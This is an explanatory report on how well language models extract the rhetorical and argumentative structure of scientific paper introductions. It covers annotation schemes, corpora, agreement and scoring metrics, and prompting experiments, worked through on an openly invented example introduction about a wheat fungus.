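# Extracting the argument of a scientific paper from its introduction with language models

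## How an introduction argues, and the terms for describing it

In the introduction of a scientific paper, the authors argue that a problem matters, that earlier work has left something undone, and that their study is the right response. Language models now label the purpose of each passage in an introduction, and pick out individual claims, about as consistently as trained people do. They have been much less dependable at reconstructing the inferences that connect those claims, which anyone checking the paper's reasoning would need.

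Extracting the argument of an introduction is a form of argument mining, the automatic identification of claims, the reasons people give for them, and the relations between them in a text. How well it works depends heavily on the task. Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas (2026), in *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 label the function of every sentence in 32 published linguistics introductions. With the coarsest labels, the model matched an expert on 90.1% of sentences. Two trained graduate students, who split the same papers between them, matched the expert on 91.1%. For claims, Verma, Lüking and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction*, took a majority vote of three models on 60 sentences from sentiment-analysis papers. The vote agreed with the human majority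 about as well as the least consistent of the three human annotators agreed with the other two.

*ARCHE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on a harder task, writing out the whole chain of inference step by step for 70 introductions from *Nature Communications*. A panel of three judge models accepted 28.3% of the steps on average, and 41.4% for the best system, Gemini 2.5 Pro in its "thinking" mode. Malformed output caused part of the shortfall, and newer models have since replaced all ten.

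### Six sentences about wheat

The following introduction is an invention. Neither the fungus, nor the gene, nor the four cited papers exist.

> (1) A fungus destroys a fifth of the wheat harvest in dry regions (ref. 1). (2) Fungicides slow it but stop working within three seasons (refs. 2, 3). (3) Resistance genes last longer in rice (ref. 4). (4) Nobody has tested them in wheat. (5) We therefore inserted gene G into wheat. (6) The plants stayed healthy for five seasons.

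Someone who asks a model for "the argument" of this text could mean its rhetorical, argumentative or inferential structure. Rhetorical structure is the function of each passage in the paper. The function of sentence (4), for instance, is to show a gap in earlier work. Argumentative structure is which statements support or attack which others. Here, (4) is a reason for (5). Inferential structure is the kind of inference that leads from premises to conclusion, together with any premises the authors left out. For example, sentence (3) is about rice, and it bears on wheat only if wheat resembles rice in this respect, which is a premise the authors don't state.

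Replacing "rice" with "seaweed" in (3) shows why these need separate treatment. The sentence would still review earlier research, and the authors would still offer it as a reason for (5), so the rhetorical labels and the map of supports would stay the same. But the inference would be very weak, because almost nobody would grant that wheat resembles seaweed in this respect.

### Moves and steps

The standard description of rhetorical structure in introductions is the linguist John Swales's "Create a Research Space" (CARS) model. In this model, authors make three rhetorical moves, each a stretch of text with one job, and carry out each move through smaller steps.

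| Move | What the authors do | Steps | Wheat sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish a territory | Show that the topic matters and what people know about it | Claiming centrality; making topic generalizations; reviewing previous research | 1, 2, 3 |
| Establish a niche | Show that something is missing | Counter-claiming; indicating a gap; raising a question; continuing a tradition | 4 |
| Occupy the niche | Present the study as the response | Outlining purposes; announcing present research; announcing principal findings; indicating article structure | 5, 6 |

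Labelling even the wheat example takes some judgement. Sentence (1) makes the topic look important but also carries a citation, so one annotator might label it as claiming centrality and another as reviewing previous research. Use of the steps also varies by field. Expert annotators found no counter-claiming in the linguistics introductions that Sadallah and colleagues used. In *Quantitative metrics to the CARS model in academic discourse in biology introductions* (Lam and Nnamoko, 2024), a single annotator labelled 50 preprints and assigned 29 of 139 niche passages to counter-claiming.

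Authors also depart from the order in the table. By GPT-5.5's labels, 66% of the 76 linguistics introductions in the full corpus return to a move after leaving it, and 28% omit a move. In *Argumentative Zoning*, Teufel (1999) found similar departures in computational linguistics. Six of her 80 papers opened with their specific goal, and 14 introductions contained no explicit goal statement. She also thought many of Swales's definitions were too vague for groups of annotators to apply. For example, "continuing a tradition" differs from "indicating a gap" only in that the authors challenge earlier work more weakly.

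Teufel and Moens (2002) point out in *Summarising Scientific Articles* that a move label relates a passage to the overall message of the paper but does not specify how the passage relates to the neighbouring text. Labelling (3) as a review of previous research therefore does not show that (3) is a reason for (5).

### Claims, reasons and the links between them

A claim is a statement that the author wants the reader to accept and that someone could dispute. Verma and colleagues use a stricter definition for their annotators, who mark a sentence only if it makes a contestable and verifiable assertion about a task, dataset, method or similar entity. Sentence (4) is a claim under the general definition, but the authors cite nothing for it, and a single overlooked field trial would refute it. Sentence (5) reports what the authors did, which hardly anyone would dispute. They want the reader to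 accept that inserting the gene was sensible, but only the word "therefore" implies this claim.

A premise is a statement given as a reason for a claim. A statement can be both a claim and a premise. For example, "fungicides stop working within three seasons" is a claim that needs its own support, and also a premise for trying something else. Evidence is a premise that reports data, an observation or a published finding. Sentence (6) is evidence for a further, unstated claim that gene G protects wheat for longer than fungicides do.

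A claim can also be classed as an own claim, which concerns the authors' own work, as in (6), or a reported claim, which they attribute to earlier work, as in (3). Citations usually mark the difference, but authors writing for fellow experts sometimes leave it unmarked. Teufel and Moens's trained annotators had persistent trouble separating the authors' own statements from general background, and the two researchers suspect that in some papers only readers who already know the field can tell them apart.

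Support and attack are the two basic relations. One statement supports another if it gives a reason for it, and attacks it if it gives a reason against it. In the wheat introduction, (1), (2), (3) and (4) all support the unwritten claim behind (5). The only attack is in the second half of (2), which counts against the idea that farmers could go on relying on fungicides. Some researchers add a third relation, undercut, which denies that a premise is a good reason without denying the premise itself. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) uses all three in its graphs of premises and conclusions. A reviewer who wrote "the rice disease infects plants in a different way" would undercut the link between (3) and (5) without denying (3).

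Support means that the authors offer one statement as a reason for another. Neither support nor any of the other relations indicates whether a reason is good. The plan for *CRITICS* (2026), a project on critical thinking in science education, lists insensitivity to the factual content of scientific arguments as a weakness of current methods.

### What the inference needs and the text omits

An implicit premise is a statement that an inference depends on but the text does not express. If we add the premise "wheat resembles rice in this respect", the step from (3) is an ordinary argument by analogy: resistance genes last longer in rice, wheat is similar, so they will probably last longer in wheat. Li and colleagues require a model to label each such step as deduction, induction or abduction. The wheat text also does not state that gene G is a resistance gene, or what resistance genes last longer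 *than*.

Li and colleagues allow a statement in the reconstructed chain to come from the introduction, the abstract of a cited paper, or the model itself. The sentences that the model adds are the hardest to score because there is no passage to compare them with. For example, "Resistance genes behave alike in all cereals" would fill the gap between (3) and (5) as well as the premise about wheat and rice, but it is a much stronger claim, and the paper's authors might reject it. Adding it would make the reconstructed argument easier to attack than the one in the paper.

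Implicit premises also make it harder to classify the relations between statements. According to *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), a model must identify these premises even to decide whether one statement supports or attacks another. *AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents* (2026) lists implicit relations between passages among the problems that remain difficult, although language models have improved results overall.

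### Why introductions

Introductions are short but contain a lot of argument. The 70 that Li and colleagues collected average 30.9 sentences and 27 citations, nearly one per sentence. In the biology preprints of Lam and Nnamoko, the mean length ranges from 715 words in animal behaviour to 1,078 in ecology, and reviewing previous research is the only step that appears in every introduction. A model can process a whole introduction at once, along with the abstracts of the papers it cites. Li and colleagues put the cost of doing so at about four dollars per paper for all ten of their models combined. Readers can use the citations to check a reported claim that seems doubtful.

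An introduction mostly lacks the methods and the results. *Micropublications* (2013), a scheme for representing biomedical arguments, describes a full chain of scientific support in which statements and data support a claim, and methods support the data. An introduction usually gives only the statements. In the human-written introductions of Sadallah and colleagues, only 3.2% of the labelled segments announce findings. The wheat authors say in their introduction that their plants stayed healthy for five seasons, but not how many plants they grew, whether the fungus ever reached the field, or how unmodified wheat did next to them. No model can extract a defence of (6) from these six sentences, because the authors put it elsewhere. Li and colleagues accept that, by leaving out methods and results, they may underestimate how well a model reasons across a whole study.

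The introduction may be a poor place to start for someone interested mainly in a paper's own claims. Verma and colleagues drew fewer of their sentences from introductions because introductions often contain standard definitions and generic statements of contribution, which fall outside their definition of a claim.

### From genre analysis to prompted models

The field grew out of genre analysis, the study of the conventions that writers follow in a given type of text. Swales worked from collections of research articles and listed fixed phrases that tend to accompany each move, but he did not aim to detect the moves automatically. Teufel turned the idea into a task for a computer in her 1999 thesis. Her scheme, argumentative zoning, gives every sentence of a paper one of seven labels: the paper's aim, the authors' own work, general background, other people's work, contrast with that work,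 reliance on it, or the paper's layout. She labelled papers with the help of trained annotators and fitted simple statistical classifiers to features of the sentences, such as set phrases and who the grammatical subject was. Another group adapted zoning to biology in 2006, and Teufel and two colleagues extended it to chemistry in 2009. From the late 2010s, as Verma and colleagues recount, researchers also annotated full papers for claims and trained neural networks to find them. By 2024 Kim and Lu were asking ChatGPT to label the moves and steps of applied-linguistics introductions.

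Asking in this way is called prompting, and its two main forms are zero-shot and few-shot. A zero-shot prompt gives the model instructions but no solved examples. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a study of exaggeration in papers, uses one to classify a sentence as either an original claim by the authors or background. The prompt contains the sentence, the paper's abstract and introduction, and definitions of the two labels. A few-shot prompt also includes a few solved examples. Sadallah and colleagues gave their model the human annotators' manual and three introductions labelled by the expert, chosen to range from 3 to 18 segments. They also had the model write a one-sentence rationale before each label. Fine-tuning, the main alternative to prompting, changes the model itself by training it further on labelled examples.

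### Scoring the output

Researchers score a model against a human reference annotation, which is the set of labels people gave the same text. Suppose the reference for the wheat introduction marks (1), (2), (3), (4) and (6) as claims, and a model returns (2), (3), (5) and (6). Three of the model's four answers are right.

- **Precision** is the share of extracted items that are right: 3/4 = 0.75.
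- **Recall** is the share of true items that the model found: 3/5 = 0.60.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either one is low. A model with perfect precision and a recall of 0.10 has an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average of the two is 0.55. If a task has several labels, researchers often compute F1 for each and average the results, which they call macro F1.

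Accuracy, the share of decisions that are right, can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. In *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025) asked models whether a sentence supports a given claim, contradicts it, or does neither. The answer is "neither" for 98% of the pairs, so a program that always gave that answer would be about 98% accurate. OpenAI's o3 scored 99% on accuracy but 49.8 out of 100 on F1.

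Agreement between annotators has the same weakness, and the usual remedy is to subtract the agreement that chance would produce. The best-known coefficient is kappa:

K = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

Here P(A) is the observed agreement and P(E) is the agreement expected if annotators labelled at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Suppose two annotators each mark 40 of 100 sentences as claims and agree on 88 of the 100. Expected agreement is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.75. If each had marked only 5 sentences, expected agreement would be 0.905, and observed agreement of 0.92 would give a kappa of only about 0.16. Krippendorff's alpha, which appears in many of the same studies, corrects for chance in a similar way.

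The threshold for acceptable agreement is partly a convention. Teufel and Moens's three annotators gave identical labels 87% of the time, for a kappa of 0.71. That is marginally reliable on Krippendorff's scale and "substantial" on Landis and Koch's more lenient one.

Human agreement also limits how high a model can meaningfully score. Teufel and Moens treat human performance as the upper bound on a subjective task, since the best a system can do is be indistinguishable from another annotator. When Sadallah and colleagues moved from the three moves to the ten finer steps, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell to 69.4%, but the trained students reached only 75.2%.

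## Choosing what to annotate and measuring how far experts agree

Scoring a model requires papers that people have labelled by hand. Before labelling, they must decide how much text each label covers, which labels to use, whether to link labelled passages, and whether to write in premises that the authors left out. Lopes Cardoso, Sousa-Silva and colleagues found in *Argumentation models and their use in corpus annotation* (2023) that most projects make these choices to suit their own texts and purposes. Results from one hand-labelled collection, or corpus, are therefore hard to compare with results from another.

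### Sentences, clauses or free spans

The simplest unit is the sentence. *Linking the Thoughts* (Kirschner, Eckle-Kohler and Gurevych, 2015) treats every sentence as one component of the argument, so its annotators never had to decide where a claim begins or ends. This suits sentence (5) of the wheat introduction, which can stand in for the unwritten claim behind it. It works poorly for sentence (2), which gives both a reason for using fungicides and a reason against but can have only one label. Dividing the text into clauses would separate the two reasons but leave the second clause without a subject.

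The other option is to let annotators mark any stretch of text. *An Argument-Annotated Corpus of Scientific Publications* (Lauscher, Glavaš and Ponzetto, 2018) does this for Sci-Arg, a corpus of computer graphics papers. Its components range from a single word to several sentences, and a special link joins the pieces of a claim that other text interrupts. Free spans capture arguments within a sentence, which whole-sentence annotation misses. *Full-Text Argumentation Mining on Scientific Publications* (Binder, Verma and Hennig, 2022) reports a manual check of a sample of a model's output on Sci-Arg, in which 85% of the correctly predicted support links joined two parts of the same sentence. However, free spans also let annotators disagree about where each component begins and ends, as well as about its label.

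### How many labels

Many schemes start from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, which has six components. A claim rests on data, and a warrant is the general rule that allows the data to support the claim. The other three are backing for the warrant, a qualifier that marks how strong the claim is, and a rebuttal that gives the circumstances in which the claim fails. Lauscher and colleagues had two expert annotators look for all six in a few papers. The annotators found claims and data but none of the other four.

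Sci-Arg therefore has only three labels: own claim, background claim and data. A background claim can be a reported claim or a general belief in the field. Data is close to evidence as described in the first section, but also includes bare citations and the conditions under which a claim holds. The smaller set is easier to apply, but it has no label for warrants such as "wheat resembles rice in this respect".

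*Annotating Arguments in Scientific Publications*, the instructions by Lauscher, Glavaš and colleagues (2018), leaves much to the annotator's judgement even with only three labels. Under its rules, sentences (1), (3) and (4) are background claims, and each of the four citations is a separate piece of data. Sentence (5) probably gets no label, because the rules exclude sentences in which authors announce what they are doing without claiming anything about it. The graph then lacks the conclusion that most of the introduction leads up to. Sentence (6) could be data, because it reports an experimental result, or an own claim, if the annotator thinks someone could dispute it. Lauscher and colleagues expect introductions to consist mostly of background claims, but warn that a very conservative annotator might not mark any.

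More labels allow a more detailed description but leave annotators more room to disagree. Verma and colleagues' annotators reached an alpha of 0.80 when deciding whether a sentence makes a claim, but 0.46 when choosing among 13 types of assertion.

### Links and missing premises

Some corpora contain labels but no links. They take less work to make and are enough to train a model to list claims, but not to identify which claims the authors use as reasons for others. Annotating links requires far more decisions. Kirschner and colleagues point out that a text of 100 sentences contains 4,950 possible pairs, of which only 1–2% are usually related. Besides support and attack, their annotators could mark one sentence as a detail of another, such as a definition, or join sentences that make sense only together.

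Even a complete set of links can leave out how reasons combine. Lopes Cardoso and colleagues describe several patterns from the philosopher James Freeman's work. In a *serial* argument, one statement supports a second, which supports a third. In a *convergent* argument, two premises each support the conclusion independently. In a *linked* argument, they support it only together. Sci-Arg records support between pairs of components, so it represents both convergent and linked arguments as two arrows pointing at one claim. Someone checking a paper needs to know which kind it is, because refuting one premise defeats a linked argument but only weakens a convergent one.

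Annotators can also add premises that the authors left unstated. Moser and Mercer (2020), in *Use of Claim Graphing and Argumentation Schemes in Biomedical Literature*, did this for five biochemistry papers. In one of these, the authors observe that certain pairs of positions on two protein chains form the most chemical bonds, and conclude that those positions are close together. Moser added the missing premise that positions have to be close to form such a bond, which lets a reader check the inference. As with the premise about wheat and rice, however, annotators cannot tell from the text how strong the added premise should be.

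*Annotation scope*, a set of guidelines for marking entities and relations in text, sets the opposite rule. Annotators may use their knowledge of the world to interpret a passage, but every annotation must have an explicit basis in its words. This makes annotations easier to compare but rules out implicit premises.

### The main corpora

Sci-Arg covers 40 English-language papers from the introduction onwards. It has 12,289 components, of which 5,445 are own claims, 2,751 background claims and 4,093 data. Lauscher and colleagues count 5,790 support and 696 attack relations. Ruosch, Sarasua and Bernstein (2025), in *Mining Inter-Document Argument Structures in Scientific Papers for an Argument Web*, count only 1,996 relations in total. Their figure probably covers just the 12 papers they held out for testing, since the original counts average 162 relations per paper, or about 1,950 for 12.

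The graphs in Sci-Arg are fragmented. A connected group contains 2.1 components on average, and a typical paper has 63 claims with no links. Lauscher and colleagues suggest that either the authors argue in very short chains or the annotators had trouble noticing connections between distant passages. They also ranked the claims in each paper with PageRank, an algorithm that ranks items highly when other highly ranked items link to them. A background claim came first in 30 of the 40 papers. They take this to mean that graphics researchers argue more for the research gap and the motivation than for the impact of their work, which makes the introduction more important to the argument than its length would suggest.

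Kirschner and colleagues' corpus is more relevant here because it consists of introductions and discussions. They chose 24 German papers on educational topics such as bullying and learning motivation, and left out the methods and results because those sections usually contain little reasoning. At least three people annotated each paper, which took about two hours. The corpus has 2,743 sentences, and each annotator drew about 85 links per paper on average. Around 70% of the links join neighbouring sentences. The corpus's main limitation for this report is that its texts are in German and come from a single field.

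### Why abstracts are a poor substitute

Much of the other annotated material consists of abstracts, partly because full papers take a long time to label. Binder and colleagues describe several such corpora. One contains 60 computational linguistics abstracts, in which Accuosto and Saggion marked argumentative units and relations. Another contains 500 medical abstracts, in which Mayer and colleagues marked claims, evidence, support and attack.

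Abstracts generally contain no citations, as Ruosch and colleagues note, but citations provide much of the support in an introduction. Of the 1,996 relations they counted in Sci-Arg, 568 (28%) have a cited paper at one end, and all but one of these are support relations. That share is for whole papers and may well be higher in introductions. If we delete the citations from the wheat introduction, sentences (1), (2) and (3) look as unsupported as (4), although only (4) cites no source in the original. A model that has learned only from abstracts has had no examples of this kind of support.

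Abstracts are also more concise and standardized than full papers, according to Binder and colleagues. Mayer and colleagues' best model reached an F1 of 0.69 for extracting components and relations from medical abstracts. Binder and colleagues' model reached 0.31 on Sci-Arg under relaxed matching. The two teams used different texts, models and matching rules, and neither trained a model on abstracts and then tested it on introductions, so the gap only roughly indicates how much harder full papers are.

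### Agreement on Sci-Arg

Four people annotated Sci-Arg after five rounds of training (Lauscher, Glavaš and colleagues, 2018, *Investigating the Role of Argumentation in the Rhetorical Analysis of Scientific Publications*). In each round, all four labelled the same paper, then discussed their disagreements and, if necessary, revised the guidelines. The researchers measured agreement as F1, treating one person's annotations as the reference for another's and averaging over the pairs.

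Strict matching requires two components to have the same label and boundaries. Relaxed matching requires the same label and an overlap of at least half the shorter span. Two relations match only if they have the same type and the components at both ends match.

| Average F1 between annotators (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, relaxed | 31 | 54 | 53 | 60 | 73 |
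| Components, strict | 20 | 41 | 34 | 49 | 60 |
| Relations, relaxed | 6 | 28 | 30 | 36 | 47 |
| Relations, strict | 3 | 17 | 14 | 28 | 34 |

Ruosch and colleagues quote slightly different final figures: 72% and 60% for components, and 49% and 35% for relations.

The final agreement figures come from a single paper, so they could have been several points higher or lower with a different one. After the training, the annotators divided the remaining 35 papers among themselves, one person per paper, so there is no measure of agreement for those. The annotator the team counted as an expert was a computational linguist, and the other three came from the humanities and social sciences. The expert agreed with the others about as well as they agreed with each other, so Lauscher and colleagues conclude that the task does not require knowledge of the field. But none of the four was a graphics specialist,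 so the comparison cannot show what a specialist would have marked differently.

Agreement is lower on relations than on components, partly because annotators must agree on both components to agree on the link between them. If agreement on the two components were independent, strict agreement of 60% on components would limit agreement on relations to about 0.60 × 0.60 = 36%, and the observed figure is 34%. This estimate is rough because the two components often lie in the same sentence, so annotators probably tend to agree on both or disagree on both.

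Annotators also disagree when they don't have to choose boundaries. In Kirschner and colleagues' study, where boundaries were fixed, agreement averaged only 57% F1 on whether two nearby sentences are related, and 40% when the type of relation also had to match. Part of the disagreement came from how much each person chose to mark. One annotator drew about 50 links per paper, while two others drew 77 and 92. Most of the first annotator's links also appeared in the others' graphs, which suggests that this person marked only the most explicit arguments.

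### Two graphs of the wheat introduction

Even careful readers still disagree on some points. Suppose two people annotate the wheat introduction using whole sentences as units, and (5) stands for the claim that inserting the gene was sensible.

- **Reader A** draws 1 → 5, 2 → 5, 3 → 5 and 4 → 5. The damage, the failure of fungicides, the success in rice and the lack of tests in wheat are four reasons for the experiment.
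- **Reader B** draws 2 → 1, 1 → 5, 3 → 5 and 4 → 5. Fungicides stop working, which is why the fungus still destroys a fifth of the harvest, and that loss is a reason for the experiment.

The text has no "because" or "therefore" between (1) and (2), so both graphs fit it. A third reader might treat (2) and (3) as one linked reason, since "last longer" implies a comparison with fungicides. If A's graph is the reference and a model produces B's, three of the model's four links match, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75, even though B's graph also fits the text.

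Kirschner and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a real paper. Its authors write that school grades have severe consequences, that students with good grades have many career options, and that teachers' judgements must therefore be accurate. The first claim can support the second, which then supports the third, or the first two can jointly support the third. The researchers believe that many passages have several correct analyses, especially those without connecting words.

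They also devised a score that gives partial credit for indirect connections. For each link in one graph, the score is one divided by the length of the shortest path between the same two sentences in the other graph, or zero if there is no path. In the wheat example, A's link from 2 to 5 earns half a point, because B gets from 2 to 5 in two steps. A's graph is 87.5% contained in B's, and B's is 75% contained in A's, for an F1 of 0.81. This is fairer than 0.75, but it still counts one defensible reading as partly wrong.

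### Reading a model's score against a human one

A model's score has to be compared with a human score from the same task. In Sci-Arg, people had to find the components themselves before relating them, and their F1 for relations was 0.34 under strict matching. When the model that Binder and colleagues tested also had to find the components, its F1 was 0.21, which is 62% of the human score. Its F1 rose to 0.74 when it was given the components that humans had marked, but that score isn't comparable with the human one because the people didn't have this help.

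The human reference can also be wrong. Binder and colleagues examined 255 candidate relations by hand and judged the human label questionable in 16% of them, most often because a support link between two own claims was missing. In one case, the annotator had drawn the arrow from the conclusion to the reason, and the model had predicted the correct direction. Some of the model's apparent errors were therefore improvements on the reference. The 16% is not an estimate for the whole corpus, because the researchers chose the 255 relations from particular categories of correct and incorrect predictions.

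Evidence raises a similar difficulty, because several passages in a paper may support the same claim. In *Can AI Validate Science?* (2025), pairs of annotators labelled 30 papers and reached a kappa of 0.66 for claims but only 0.30 for evidence. The researchers explain that annotators often chose different but valid passages. Evidence sentences also made up less than 0.3% of the text, so small differences in selection greatly affected kappa. The models used as annotators in *RIGOURATE* also varied in their selections, usually choosing the same core evidence but different amounts of the surrounding text.

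### Whether better training would close the gap

Low agreement may reflect poor preparation more than real ambiguity, and Sci-Arg's own training rounds are good evidence for this. Relaxed agreement on relations rose from 6% to 47%, and 11 points of that gain came in the last round. The team stopped while agreement was still rising, so 47% may be well below what these annotators could have reached. Binder and colleagues recommend further rounds of annotation, perhaps with several experts in the field, or a simpler scheme.

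Studies of rhetorical labels, which Kirschner and colleagues compare, also suggest that preparation helps. In Teufel's experiments with seven labels, chance-corrected agreement among untrained annotators with one page of instructions ranged from 0.35 to 0.72 across groups. The three trained annotators, who had 17 pages, reached 0.71. Ten years later, Teufel and her colleagues matched that figure on chemistry papers with 15 labels and 111 pages of guidelines. But a long manual doesn't guarantee high agreement, since three experts in another project had 45 pages for 11 labels and reached only 0.55.

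Simplifying the task also improves agreement. Stab and Gurevych gave annotators of student essays the premises and claims in advance, and chance-corrected agreement on support and attack was 0.80, though essays are shorter and simpler than papers. In *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026), annotators judged 300 proposed links between papers instead of finding links themselves, and reached a kappa of 0.74. Judging proposed links is probably the least laborious way to evaluate a model's graph, and it lets annotators accept more than one reading, but it cannot reveal links the model missed.

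The objection is partly right, because the published figures are not fixed limits on how far annotators can agree. But Kirschner and colleagues' annotators also had a ten-page manual and practised on five papers, and they still disagreed often. They agreed most where the text contained explicit signals such as "therefore", or "however" together with a negation. Training annotators cannot add these signals to a text that lacks them.

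A guideline can force agreement in these cases. If it required readers to attach every reason to the nearest claim it could support, both readers of the wheat introduction would draw 2 → 1. Their agreement would rise to 100%, but a model that returned Reader A's graph would lose marks for breaking a convention, even though its reading is just as good.

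## Dividing an introduction into rhetorical moves

Labelling the moves is a sensible first step, because it doesn't require linking statements to each other and trained people agree on the labels fairly well. Sadallah and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how to do it with a recent model. They took their texts and expert labels from a corpus of 80 applied-linguistics papers, 20 from each of four levels of journal prestige, and used the 76 that were not behind paywalls. D'Agostino, Sheikh Asadi and Musi released the corpus in May 2026, in *A Resource on Dialogical Moves in Native and Non-Native Academic Writers*, to compare native and non-native academic writers of English. They reported that automatic annotation with language models "remains challenging".

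### The procedure

GPT-5.5 receives one whole introduction at a time, along with the annotators' manual, the three worked examples and a long set of instructions. The instructions give the model these tasks:

1. Divide the introduction into segments. They must cover the whole text in order, and none may begin or end in the middle of a sentence. A new segment starts only where the function of the text changes.
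2. Decide which move each segment belongs to, and then which step within that move. Choosing the move first reduces the options from eleven steps to three or four.
3. Write a one-sentence rationale for each segment, and only then give its label.

The rationale is adapted from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The reported comparisons vary how the model divides the text but not whether it writes a rationale, so it is unclear how much the rationale helps.

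Sadallah and colleagues also tried early versions of the prompt on ten introductions that they excluded from the final test. They studied the errors and added rules for cases that are easy to confuse, such as how to tell "continuing a tradition" from "indicating a gap", or a statement of purpose from a description of the present study. Another instruction is to label each segment by what the author is doing at that point, not by connecting words or paragraph breaks.

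### Finding boundaries and labels together

The researchers first tried two simpler designs. In one, the model only marked where the function of the text changed, leaving the labels for later. It found too few changes, producing an average of 6.6 segments per introduction compared with the expert's 9.6. Because the model didn't have to name each passage's function, it may have overlooked changes of function within a single topic. In the wheat introduction, for example, sentences (1) and (2) are both about the fungus, but (1) shows that the problem matters and (2) reviews what people have tried.

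In the other design, the model labelled each sentence separately, with only the neighbouring sentences as context, and a program merged adjacent sentences that had the same label. This produced too many segments, 10.5 against the expert's 9.2. A review of earlier work often runs for several sentences, and a single stray label in the middle splits it into three segments.

In a pilot on 16 papers, finding boundaries and labels together raised the F1 for boundaries from 0.50 to 0.71. In preliminary tests, GPT-5.5 chose the right step for 77.3% of sentences, Gemini 3.1 Pro for 76.2%, and Claude Opus 4.8 for 70.8%. The gap between the top two is too small to show which is better.

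### The wheat introduction, labelled

Applied to the wheat introduction, the procedure could produce the following result, written here by hand.

| Sentences | Rationale | Move | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Presents the disease as a serious problem | Establish a territory | Claiming centrality |
| 2, 3 | Reports what earlier studies found about fungicides and resistance genes | Establish a territory | Reviewing previous research |
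| 4 | Points out a test that nobody has done | Establish a niche | Indicating a gap |
| 5 | Describes what the authors did | Occupy the niche | Announcing present research |
| 6 | Gives the main result | Occupy the niche | Announcing principal findings |

Suppose the expert reads (1) as a review of previous research, the other defensible reading. The expert then has one segment for (1) to (3), where the model has two. The model labels all six sentences with the right move and five of them (83%) with the right step. It marks all three of the expert's boundaries plus a fourth, so its boundary precision is 0.75, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 0.86. One debatable label has therefore lowered the step and boundary scores but not the move score.

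### How the model compares with trained annotators

The main test used 32 introductions, eight from each level of journal prestige. The researchers scored the model and the two trained students against the expert, counting a boundary as correct if it fell within five characters of the expert's.

| Measure | Students | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right move (share of sentences) | 0.911 | 0.901 |
| Boundaries (F1) | 0.756 | 0.725 |
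| Right step (share of sentences) | 0.752 | 0.694 |

The 32 introductions average about 600 words, so together they contain perhaps 800 sentences. The difference on moves is then about eight sentences, which could easily be chance. The difference on steps is about 45 sentences and is more likely to be real. However, only one student annotated each introduction, so the human scores depend heavily on how closely the two students happened to agree with the expert.

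The model assigns the wrong step to 30.6% of sentences but the wrong move to only 9.9%, so in about two thirds of its step errors, it assigns another step from the correct move.

| Step | Students (F1) | GPT-5.5 (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming centrality | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Making topic generalizations | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Reviewing previous research | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Continuing a tradition | 0.23 | 0.32 |
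| Indicating a gap | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Raising a question | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Outlining purposes | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Announcing present research | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Announcing principal findings | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Indicating article structure | 0.92 | 0.92 |

"Claiming centrality" is the model's most serious weakness, because the step is common and the students did much better on it. The model most likely confuses it with the other two territory steps. The prompt includes a rule for choosing among the three and a paragraph written to contrast them, which suggests that they caused trouble during development. The distinction can be very fine. For example, "vocabulary is essential to reading" claims centrality, while "vocabulary affects reading" is a generalization about the topic.

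"Continuing a tradition" and "raising a question" have even lower scores, but the students also did badly on them. Both are rare, with perhaps ten segments each in the test, so one or two different decisions would change these scores a lot.

The most useful step for extracting a paper's argument is probably "indicating a gap", since the gap is usually the authors' main reason for doing the study. The model identified this step as well as the students did. It was less reliable at identifying announcements of findings, so a list of the paper's results built from these labels would need checking.

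### From trained classifiers to prompts

Teachers of academic writing built the first programs to label Swales's moves, because they wanted to give students automatic feedback. They trained classifiers on sentences that people had labelled. Cotos and Pendar, for example, used 1,020 introductions from 51 disciplines, and their classifier chose the right move for 72.6% of test sentences.

In *Automatic Detection of the CaRS Framework in Scholarly Writing*, Omotola, Nnamoko and colleagues (2025) worked with far less data, the 50 biology introductions that Lam and Nnamoko had collected. They used a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, and trained a standard classifier on those lists. The classifier chose the right move 79% of the time, only 12 percentage points more often than a program that always chose establishing the territory, the move made by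 67% of the sentences in this corpus. When the classifier had to choose only among the four niche steps, it was right 75% of the time.

Kim and Lu (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to label applied-linguistics introductions, giving it only a description of the moves and steps. It chose the right move for 28.5% of sentences and the right step for 11.3%. Fine-tuning it on 80 labelled papers raised these figures to 92.3% and 80.2%. GPT-5.5 reached about the same accuracy on moves with three worked examples instead of 80 training papers. The comparison is loose because the test papers differ, but it suggests that newer models need far less labelled data to identify moves.

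The same may not be true of steps, on which the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scored about 11 points higher than the prompted GPT-5.5, even though it had more labels to choose from. *Kim & Lu (2024) Prompt versions*, a text comparison posted online, contains two prompts attributed to Kim and Lu, with 22 step labels. But those prompts also allow several labels per sentence, which can change what counts as a correct answer, and Kim and Lu tested on only about ten papers. Fine-tuning a current model on the linguistics corpus would be a fairer test.

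Some much higher scores come from an easier task. Bolaños (2025) tested 37 models on classifying the rhetorical roles of single sentences from several disciplines, and the best passed 96% F1 after fine-tuning. The study used a new set of labels, designed to be unambiguous so that programs can apply them reliably. Swales did not design his steps for this, and even the trained students matched the expert on only three quarters of sentences.

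### The pull toward the textbook order

A sentence's position is a useful clue to its function. In the biology introductions of Lam and Nnamoko, the most common sequence of three different steps is the textbook opening of claiming centrality, generalizing about the topic, and reviewing previous research, which occurs 34 times in 50 papers. A model that relies too much on position will therefore do well on typical introductions and make its errors on those that follow another order.

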